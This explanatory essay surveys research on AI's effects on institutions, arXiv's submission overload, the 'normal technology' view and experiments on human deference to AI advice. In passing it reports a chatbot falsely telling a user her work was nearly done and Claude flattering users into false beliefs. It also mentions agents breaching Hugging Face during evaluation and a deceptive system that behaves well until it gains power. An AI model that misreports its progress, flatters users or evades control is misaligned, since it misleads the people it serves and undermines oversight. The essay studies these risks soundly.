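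Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to work. He makes this point in the abstract of his response, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. Real courts are slow and expensive, and many people go to court without a lawyer. For them, the alternative to imperfect advice from AI is often no advice. Perlman's law school is an enthusiastic adopter of AI and he drafted the response with the help of Anthropic's Claude, as Paul Horwitz notes in his review of the exchange for Jotwell, but neither fact invalidates Perlman's objection.

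Horwitz himself questions whether AI is the cause. Public trust in institutions had been falling for years before generative AI appeared, and staff had already become less willing to accept hierarchy. He mentions the staff revolt at the *New York Times* in 2020, when reporters demanded a say over the opinion pages, which a separate department ran. He thinks AI may be speeding up a decline that had already begun. Newspapers also survived the move from typewriters to computers, although Horwitz grants that this comparison doesn't address the concern about how people inside an institution relate to one another.

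Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces truly original ideas has dated badly, because AI systems have since solved long-open problems in mathematics. Their argument about legitimacy does not depend on this claim, since a tax demand without reasons would be just as hard to accept from a brilliant system. A better objection is that designers could build systems that do give reasons. Gary Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, warmly praises their article but says it applies to current approaches, not to every possible kind of AI.

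Hartzog and Silbey anticipate this reply. They consider a proposal to use AI in public offices only where a named person remains accountable, staff can check that the system works, and the office stays legitimate, but argue that people under pressure to save money or time will weaken such rules. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which cut out the staff who had checked cases by hand, supports their argument. But it ran on simple software, which suggests that officials can do this kind of damage with or without AI. Separating the effects of AI from those of bad management would require comparing similar courts or universities that adopted AI to different degrees.

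### Institutions that receive too much

An institution that refuses to use AI can still suffer from other people's use of it. Many institutions have relied, without planning to, on the effort of writing to limit how many submissions they receive. Researchers seldom submitted ten papers a month because writing that many took too much work. AI removes this limit, while the number of people who read the submissions stays about the same.

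The best-documented example is arXiv, the website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators briefly check each submission to keep out work that does not belong there. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions took eight years to double the first time and about two the second. The papers also generated almost 9,000 support requests in a month. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) reports that arXiv has between 150 and 300 moderators, which means at least 130 papers each.

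The quality of an archive can fall even when its moderators work as hard as before. Suppose an archive receives 1,000 papers a month, of which 800 are sound, and its moderators accept all the sound papers and one in ten of the others. About 2% of the accepted papers are then unsound. If AI adds another 1,000 papers a month, all of them unsound, the share rises to 13%. If the moderators also accept one in five unsound papers, because they have half the time for each paper, it rises to 23%.

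Many of the extra papers on arXiv itself are worth reading. *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, a report by the Polish radio station RMF24, describes AI-written papers that solve known problems correctly but explain the solutions so poorly that mathematicians struggle to understand them. In the report, the mathematician Terence Tao warns that publishing masses of discoveries without context could harm the field. Better AI would produce fewer wrong papers, but it might produce too many correct ones for people to absorb.

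The archive had already tightened its rules several times. It began to enforce its limits on computer science review articles and opinion pieces more strictly because language models, as 404 Media reported, had made it quick to write papers without new research. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Signs of unchecked output, according to CERN Courier (2026), include references to papers that do not exist and a chatbot's instruction to fill in the real numbers. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) approved of the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it on such a scale.

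On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris called this a stopgap while the archive improved its moderation tools and worked out what to expect of authors who use AI. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152.

The record does not prove that the cap failed. October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%, whereas monthly submissions had risen by half in the year to September. One month is too short to tell whether the cap slowed the growth or the growth paused for other reasons. The cap can also be avoided, because a paper counts only against the person who uploads it. Co-authors in a large collaboration can take turns, as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. Three colleagues could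 upload six joint papers a month.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told The Insider (2026) that a fairly small share of authors sends many poor papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. The cap of two papers a month restrains those authors. It was not designed to reduce the number of people who submit, and it does not affect thousands of others who each used to write one paper a year and now write three.

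Courts may face the same problem with fewer ways to respond, because an archive can turn papers away but a court generally has to consider even a badly written claim. People who could not afford a lawyer can now produce a long legal argument in minutes. Perlman would count this as better access to justice, and it may well be, but a judge still has to read the argument. The available figures cover only the errors that judges caught. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin held more than 500 court decisions about invented citations and similar AI errors, but it does not measure how many filings AI helped to write or how much longer cases now take.

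Institutions have adapted to new technology before, and Hartzog and Silbey themselves give an example. When commercial legal databases offered law schools cheap access on condition that they trained students on the companies' platforms, some universities built free public databases of the law instead. Scientists are now adapting too. RMF24 describes a new site called Hexagon, which collects AI-written "pre-preprints" that people have yet to verify and understand. It could reduce some of arXiv's load if authors are willing to post there. Courts could adapt by limiting the length of filings or requiring the person who signs one to vouch for every citation.

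Some adaptations, however, replace one kind of dependence with another. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told RMF24 that looking through all the new papers every day had become impossible without AI tools that pick out the most valuable ones. Such tools may be the only way to keep an open archive usable. But a paper they overlook would go practically unread, and the companies that build the tools could gain some of the influence over science that moderators and readers used to have.

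## The view that people and institutions will stay in control

A fifth group of writers thinks that AI will cause major changes, but slowly enough for people to adapt, and that people will keep choosing how much authority to give it. They expect institutions to act much as arXiv did when its staff noticed a problem, changed a rule to limit submissions and kept making the decisions themselves.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who also worked on Princeton's study of agent reliability, argue for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but remained tools. They consider this the most likely outcome and also recommend it, because they think people can and should keep AI under control.

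They worry more about inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power than about an AI takeover, because people can cause these harms just by using AI to advance their own interests. Their view is therefore compatible with some fears about oligarchy, but it conflicts much more with the forecast that AI will soon make people unnecessary.

### Why they expect slow change

A better AI model has little effect on the economy until companies build products with it, people learn to use them, and organisations rearrange their work. In the 2026 keynote lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compares these stages with the spread of electricity.

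| Stage | Electricity in factories | AI in software development |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Scientists discovered the principles of electromagnetism | Developers improve language models |
| Innovation | Companies made electrical appliances | Companies build coding agents |
| Early adoption | Owners replaced steam boilers with electric generators and gained little | Programmers try out agents and learn better ways to use them |
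| Adaptation | Owners rebuilt factories around the assembly line, which took about 40 years | Barely begun; teams might make their own software instead of buying it |

Factory owners gained little from electricity at first because they kept the old layout, in which one central engine drove every machine through belts and gears. Electricity could power a machine anywhere, but to take advantage of this, owners had to move the machines and then change how they trained and organised their workers. Narayanan expects AI to need a similar reorganisation, and thinks it will take decades.

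Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The health-software company Epic made a sepsis-detection tool that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

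Narayanan also argues that AI speeds up only part of most jobs. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work, and the rest was deciding what to build, testing it and taking responsibility for the result. If a project takes 30 days and coding takes 10, a system that wrote the code instantly would still leave 20 days of work, making the team 1.5 times as productive. Cheaper software might then attract enough new customers to keep everyone employed. Narayanan also gives the example of radiologists, whose number has grown even though the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted about a decade ago that they would be practically extinct within five years.

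If this pattern continues, the economy will still need people, and the main cause described in the gradual disempowerment thesis will be absent. But the calculation assumes that AI cannot do the other 20 days of work, which would no longer be true if an AI system could also plan, test and maintain software.

### Who decides how much power a system gets

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a system can do from the power it has. An AI system may be able to settle benefit claims, but it has no power over claimants until an office connects it to the payment system. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing, but think people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous power. Many who expect AI to far exceed human ability doubt this and concentrate on giving it good goals.

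Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to test a system in minor roles before trusting it with major ones. In their example, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never reach a more important job. A deceptive system, however, might behave well until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an important engineering problem, but one that developers can work on by examining the system's internals and using other AI systems to detect deception.

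Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on controls that engineers already use elsewhere than have a person approve every action an AI system takes. They say that in most settings, that person would approve actions without properly checking them, or the organisation would lose out to a less careful rival. As an example of such controls, a benefits office could let its system see only the files it needs, make every refusal reversible for a month, and stop the system automatically if refusals doubled in a week. Staff would audit the results and investigate anything unusual. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will be this kind of oversight, and Narayanan compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

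Their evidence that companies will accept such limits comes partly from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax. Customers and regulators have not punished social media companies in the same way, because it is fairly obvious which company is responsible when a car hits someone, whereas researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do.

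The mistakes of Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed welfare recipients, so officials had less reason to test it carefully than a carmaker would have to test a car. Testing can also cause harm. The AI agents that breached Hugging Face were still being evaluated, which shows that agents can do damage without being given an important job. People did stop the agents in this case, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

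Two further weaknesses concern power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. This reason to pay for human control weakens as AI becomes more reliable. They also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual incentives, so they do not address the fear that a leader could use obedient AI weapons to seize a country.

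### Resilience instead of perfect prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone can prevent every failure. They recommend resilience, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) defines as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. The main alternative is nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous capabilities in a few hands, for instance by requiring a licence to release a model.

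They object that nonproliferation relies on a single barrier. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so the barrier would need constant reinforcement, and one advance that made training cheaper could break it. Resilience relies on many defences in different places. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen for suspicious orders whether or not the buyer used AI, and hospitals can look for security flaws in their software before attackers find them. A licensing system would also concentrate power in the licensed companies and the officials who grant the licences.

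Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the internet. When computer worms began to cause billions of dollars in damage, software makers issued fixes faster and paid people to report flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this transition was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal, and accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of jobs but not of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of the objection, because slow adoption does not protect against misuse when an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adapt. They also concede that governments have done too little to build resilience, and that the American government in particular has trouble coordinating many agencies,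 which their remedy requires.

### Whether AI gives people more agency

If AI works like a crane, people who use it should be able to do more of what they want. A parent could understand a child's diagnosis well enough to question a specialist, and someone who never learned an instrument could make music. Narayanan thinks such gains require effort. He spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and new ways of working with AI. He warns of a "dependence spiral" in which people use AI for tasks they have not mastered and then lose what little skill they had.

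In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated what regular users think AI does for them. Between April and July 2025 they studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, mostly through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. The main participants all used a chatbot every day. Google paid for the study and employed several of the researchers.

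Most participants felt that AI had made them more capable. They described getting tasks done faster, thinking more clearly, managing their emotions and communicating better. Fewer felt better able to deal with large institutions, and most doubted that AI gave them any influence over the labour market, government or AI itself. A German participant spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society. People can therefore feel more capable in their own lives even as society becomes harder for them to influence.

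Beacock and colleagues conclude that users weigh errors against the gains they feel, and do not simply withdraw their trust after a failure. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt that it had improved her life overall, including by helping her leave a religious cult.

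This finding casts some doubt on the claim that the market punishes unreliable AI, because developers have less reason to prevent serious failures if users stay after them. However, the researchers recruited people who already used AI daily, so anyone who had given up on it because of its errors was unlikely to be in the study. The results explain why committed users stay, but they don't measure how many other people leave.

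Self-reports are good evidence of how people feel and why they think they act as they do, but they cannot show that people have become more capable. One participant in Singapore credited AI with her higher pay, but nobody knows what she would have earned without it. The participants with the least stable lives reported the largest gains and also used AI with the fewest limits, so their reports may reflect larger benefits or a greater need for reassurance. To tell the difference, researchers could give AI to a randomly chosen group and, some months later, test what its members could do with and without AI.

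### How widely people use AI

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. These figures count businesses, so a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts as much as a bank that uses AI to approve loans.

Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 16% of American employees said they used AI at work every day, and 53% said they used it at least a few times a year. The survey measures how often people use AI but not for how long, so someone who uses it daily might do so for two minutes or eight hours. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only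 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. A tiny effect counts as much as a huge one, and companies must estimate how much of their profit came from AI. A firm that passed all its savings from AI on to customers might report no effect.

All three figures fit the prediction of slow change, especially the last. They are less informative about control, because they do not count the decisions that AI affects. If one benefits office started using AI to settle thousands of claims, the share of businesses using AI would not change.

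### Whether slow adoption would survive the gains of 2026

Capabilities have grown much faster than use. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 freelance projects, including architectural designs, animations and video games. Each project comes with written instructions, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Three evaluators compared each AI system's work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

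In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. Many agents delivered unfinished work or damaged files. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects out of 240.

The automation rate counts projects, not jobs or money. Manus's six successes were relatively cheap projects, worth $1,720 of a total of almost $144,000, or about 1.2%. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team.

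Even so, the increase could change what a client does. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, and an attempt by AI costs $20, including the time needed to check it. If the AI fails, the client hires the freelancer after all. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying AI first costs $20 and saves an average of $5 in freelancer fees. At 41.3%, it saves about $83. The client breaks even at 10%, so in this example trying AI first went from losing money to saving it within thirteen months.

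Before these results came out, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Changing how people work takes longer than making a tool available. They reported that, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

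The design of the Remote Labor Index gives this reply some support. Every project came with complete instructions, so someone had already decided what to make. The client in the example still has to check the result. Narayanan expects people to keep deciding what to make and checking the result as AI does more of the rest of the job.

Freelance work, however, has few of the barriers that slowed electrification. A client who replaces a freelancer with AI does not have to rebuild a factory or retrain staff. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. Adoption may well take decades in hospitals and courts, but it could be much faster wherever people already buy finished work by the piece.

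Slow adoption would not guarantee control either, because gradual disempowerment would also be slow. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects that AI's effects can be gradual at first even if AI is unlike past technologies. Forty years would give people time to notice a loss of influence and respond, but they would still have to agree on what to do. Public resistance might slow the process further.

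Narayanan and Kapoor say they are most likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human help. Narayanan doubts that even this would suddenly make people unnecessary, because many limits lie outside the laboratory. A new medicine, for example, may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials however quickly an AI system designs it. He also argued in July 2026 that AI was nowhere near matching the great scientific inventions of humans. That judgment now looks wrong, because AI has since solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics. The point about clinical trials still holds, but it does not apply to work that a computer can both do and check.

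## Whether people still use their own judgment when AI advises them

A caseworker who accepts an AI system's recommendation may have read the file and agreed, or may have signed without reading it. The decision looks the same either way, so researchers deliberately give people wrong advice and count how often people follow it.

Deference means following an adviser's answer instead of one's own. It is justified if the adviser is more likely to be right, as far as the person can tell. It is excessive if the person follows the advice despite having good reason to doubt it, or without making an easy check. Experiments that give people wrong advice show how much they defer, but are much worse at showing whether the deference was excessive.

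### Experiments with wrong advice

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit ignorance when a chatbot offers them an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer. A randomly chosen group could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time because few texts online mention such details.

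In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The second experiment replaced the live model, which had sometimes failed to respond, with recorded wrong answers. Participants without AI then declined 44% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 3%. In the last three experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining. In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared without participants asking for it.

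| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The AI encouraged people to guess, but its advice must also have replaced some answers they would have got right, because participants with AI gave fewer correct answers than those without it. The AI also made participants much more confident. In the third experiment, with no money at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

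Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that paying people for accuracy would make them more willing to admit ignorance, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. The second prediction failed in all three experiments. Where payment affected admissions of ignorance, the effect was small and about as large with AI as without. But payment did make people ask for advice less often (4.5 times out of six in the fourth experiment, compared with 5.3 without payment), and people with access to AI gave more correct answers when they were paid.

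The wrong advice also cost people money. In the fifth experiment, the average participant playing for money would have lost about 4 cents over the six questions without AI and about 39 cents with it. Under these rules, answering pays only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. In the third experiment, participants with AI and money at stake put their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average, so answering was a sensible choice given what they believed. A penalty for errors gives people a reason not to answer when they have doubts, but most of these participants had few doubts.

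The sums were small, all the questions were of one kind, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants checked the advice elsewhere. More important, participants could not have known that someone had picked the questions to make the chatbot fail. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the questions correctly, apart from the hardest one, so someone used to a good chatbot had some reason to believe the chatbot in the study.

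In three experiments reported in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 1,372 people attempted logic puzzles. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot raised people's confidence even after errors.

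Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (Orland, 2026) reports that participants across the three experiments accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73% of the time. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that paying participants for accuracy and giving them feedback raised the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, so they still accepted most of it. Participants received the payment and feedback together, so payment alone may have had a smaller effect.

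Both groups of researchers found that people can resist bad advice better when they have a reason to, but neither found an incentive that made them do as well as people without AI. The experiments used puzzles on a screen, with no colleagues, no professional duty and no one who would suffer from a mistake. Shaw told PsyPost that they did not fully capture how people use AI elsewhere.

### Why deference can be rational

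Whether a chatbot helps people overall depends on how often it is right. Suppose it is right with probability *q*, and that Shaw and Nave's two effects hold whatever *q* is. The average change in accuracy, in percentage points, is then

25*q* − 15(1 − *q*) = 40*q* − 15.

This is positive whenever *q* is above 37.5%. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, people gain 21 points on average, although they still accept most of its errors. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments *q* was close to zero, so AI could only do harm. This design is good for measuring deference, because sound advice cannot explain the result. But because the advice was almost always wrong, the experiments cannot show whether people who use a normal chatbot are better or worse off. The calculation also assumes that people never learn how good their chatbot is, and someone who had noticed several mistakes would probably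 follow it less.

Following every recommendation can even be the best policy. Suppose a caseworker decides 70% of claims correctly, an AI system decides 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34% of claims, made up of 27% where the AI is right and 7% where she is. If she cannot tell these cases apart, she should follow the AI every time, which gives 90% correct decisions. A researcher who added wrong advice to her queue would find that she accepted all of it, and might conclude that she had stopped using her own judgment.

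She could do better only by knowing something about when the AI errs. If she spotted a third of its errors without rejecting any good advice, the office would decide about 93% of claims correctly. Her judgment is therefore still useful, though it would consist mostly of knowing when to distrust the system. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) makes a similar distinction for software teams. A programmer can reasonably leave spelling to a spell-checker because it is a small, separate task, but a team that accepts AI-written code without scrutiny may gradually stop understanding its own software. The team may not notice, because using AI also makes people more confident.

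Many people might gain from deferring more to AI on household finance. GlobeNewswire's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes a study by Taha Choukmane and colleagues, economists at MIT and Stanford. They asked 1,000 people to write requests for financial advice, gave the requests to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and simulated lives from age 22 to 90 in which people followed the AI's advice. The simulated savers came closer than real households do to recommendations based on standard economic models, saving more while working and spreading their investments. The AI also mentioned the need for accessible cash in 83% of its answers, though only 6% of people had mentioned it.

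The advice was worse at adjusting spending after a loss of income, and results differed sharply between groups of people. The study's standard for a good decision comes from economists' models. A saver who would rather spend more while young, and understands that this leaves less for later, has not made a mistake by ignoring the advice. Deferring to a better adviser is much easier to justify on questions of fact than on questions where the answer depends on what the person wants.

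### Evidence that people listen too little

People can also defer to AI less than they should. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models two ways of misusing advice. People may treat two pieces of evidence as independent when they overlap (correlation neglect), or they may give the AI too little weight.

Suppose a caseworker has read a surgeon's report that favours refusal by odds of 3 to 1, and an employer's statement that favours approval by 4 to 1. If the two documents are independent and she had no view beforehand, the combined odds are 4 to 3 for approval. An AI system that has seen only the surgeon's report then recommends refusal. This adds no evidence, so she should not change her mind. If she treats the recommendation as a second opinion, she counts the surgeon's report twice, and the odds become 9 to 4 for refusal.

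In Kong and colleagues' model, λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The trust parameter β is the weight the person gives the AI, where 1 means no discount for distrust. A person who ignores the overlap completely can do worse with AI than alone only if

λ > 1 − β/2,

and then only if the AI is weak enough. With β = 1 and an overlap of 90%, for example, advice does harm if the AI has less than 80% as much evidence as the person. The model has a curious consequence, which is that some distrust of AI can protect people who would otherwise count evidence twice. But the harm is small. For someone who is right 76% of the time alone, double-counting at β = 1 lowers accuracy to about 75% at worst.

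The researchers then reanalysed ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone, then saw an AI's response and gave a final answer. The reanalysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Their accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with AI. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85%, but the model scored 88% on its own. Workers with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b scored 80%, about the same as the model's 79%.

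When GPT-4o disagreed with a worker's first answer, workers followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that picked the answer more likely to be correct chose GPT-4o's about 92% of the time and would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points. Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the AI's answers only about a quarter of the weight they should have (β = 0.285).

The experiment gives much better evidence that people listened too little to the AI than that they were harmed by double-counting what they already knew. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. At the workers' level of trust, it would have had to exceed 86% for double-counting to leave them worse off than having no AI. The experiment therefore offers little support for the emphasis in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, an MIT News article about the paper, which gives most prominence to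 the danger of an AI telling people what they already know (Zewe, 2026).

Even this finding should be discounted somewhat, because part of what looks like distrust may be missing information. The researchers estimated the AI's reliability on each question from as many as 50 attempts, whereas a worker saw one response. But the workers had an advantage over the simulated rule because they could read the AI's reasoning. With Llama, they beat the rule by 1.4 points, which suggests that they were using their own judgment and that it helped.

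Other studies have found the same reluctance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs, cites work by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also did not account for the overlap between the predictions and what they already knew. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, the economist Alex Moehring described people who used an AI to help them judge whether statements were true. They sometimes overrode the AI even when it was 95% confident, and did worse than it would have done alone.

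Differences between the studies probably explain much of the conflict. ChatBench workers had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and people tend to stick with a choice they have made. Most participants in the film experiments had no good answer of their own to defend. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists saw a probability, which is less persuasive than a fluent paragraph. If this explanation is right, a benefits office could reduce excessive deference by having caseworkers record a decision before they see the AI's recommendation, but the caseworkers would then also reject more good advice.

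### Potential and actual harm in real conversations

A decision to leave a partner can't be marked right or wrong like a quiz answer, so *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, uses a different standard. Under this standard, a conversation disempowers a user if it makes their beliefs less accurate, or makes their value judgments or actions less true to their own values. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

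| Kind of distortion | How it can arise | Pattern in severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a false or unfounded belief | It tells a user that technical glitches prove a surveillance plot |
| Value judgment | The user leaves moral judgments to the AI | It declares a partner toxic, and the user accepts the verdict |
| Action | The user hands over personal decisions | It writes a breakup message, and the user appears to send it unchanged |

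A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. Doctors control access to medicines and shape how patients understand their illness, which gives them an opportunity to do harm that most never use.

To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. In a test, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. This measure is lenient because it counts a grade of moderate as close enough when the human's grade was severe.

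Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two was found in fewer conversations, but more than one in 10,000. At the 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Personal subjects carried more risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, as did roughly 5% on health and on society and culture. The figure for software development was less than 1%. These percentages include moderate cases, so they are not comparable with the 0.076%.

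The researchers found less evidence of actual harm, with signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, actual action distortion in 0.018%, and actual value judgment distortion in none. Some users had ended relationships or sent angry messages because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are higher, because many people never return to a chatbot to report what happened, and those who still believe a false story have no reason to express regret.

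The figures do not show how much of this harm AI caused. A person who sends a cruel message with Claude's help might have written a worse one alone, or asked a friend who also took their side. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) points out that human advisers also tend to agree with the person who asks. In the paper's experiment, people preferred an AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed how they behaved when money was at stake, so people may like advice without following it.

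Reality distortion most often came from flattery. Claude endorsed what users already believed more often than it invented something false, and users came back for more confirmation. This looks more like the double-counting in Kong and colleagues' model than the deference in the experiments, where AI talked people out of their own answers. A chatbot that repeats a user's suspicion adds no evidence, but the user may treat the repetition as independent evidence. The user's and the AI's information overlapped little in the ChatBench questions, but the overlap is presumably close to complete here.

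The researchers also studied change over time, using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the rise, because the rate also increased within those topics. New Claude models appeared at about the same time, but the rise was gradual. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. As models improved, for instance, users may have complained less about simple failures, so troubling conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated.

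Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. They also liked conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average where there were signs that a user's actions or value judgments had actually been distorted, probably because those signs often included regret. A company that trained its models on quick ratings could therefore reward conversations that mislead people without their noticing. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict what people will like and help to train chatbots. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, it neither strongly favoured such answers nor reliably rated them lower.

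### Whether people lose skills

Someone who is right to defer to AI now can still become less able to decide for themselves later. Sharma and colleagues do not count every lost skill as disempowering. Few people with satellite navigation need to steer by the stars, for example. Losing a skill matters if people need it when AI is unavailable or wrong, or to recognise what they value.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people to test how they performed after losing AI help. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 problems with fractions. One group could use GPT-5, which had been given the solutions, in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, then lost access without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while a control group that had never had AI solved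 74% and skipped 11%.

Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. After all exclusions, the AI group had lost 3% of its members and the control group 26%, so the study compared nearly all of the AI group with the better three quarters of the control group.

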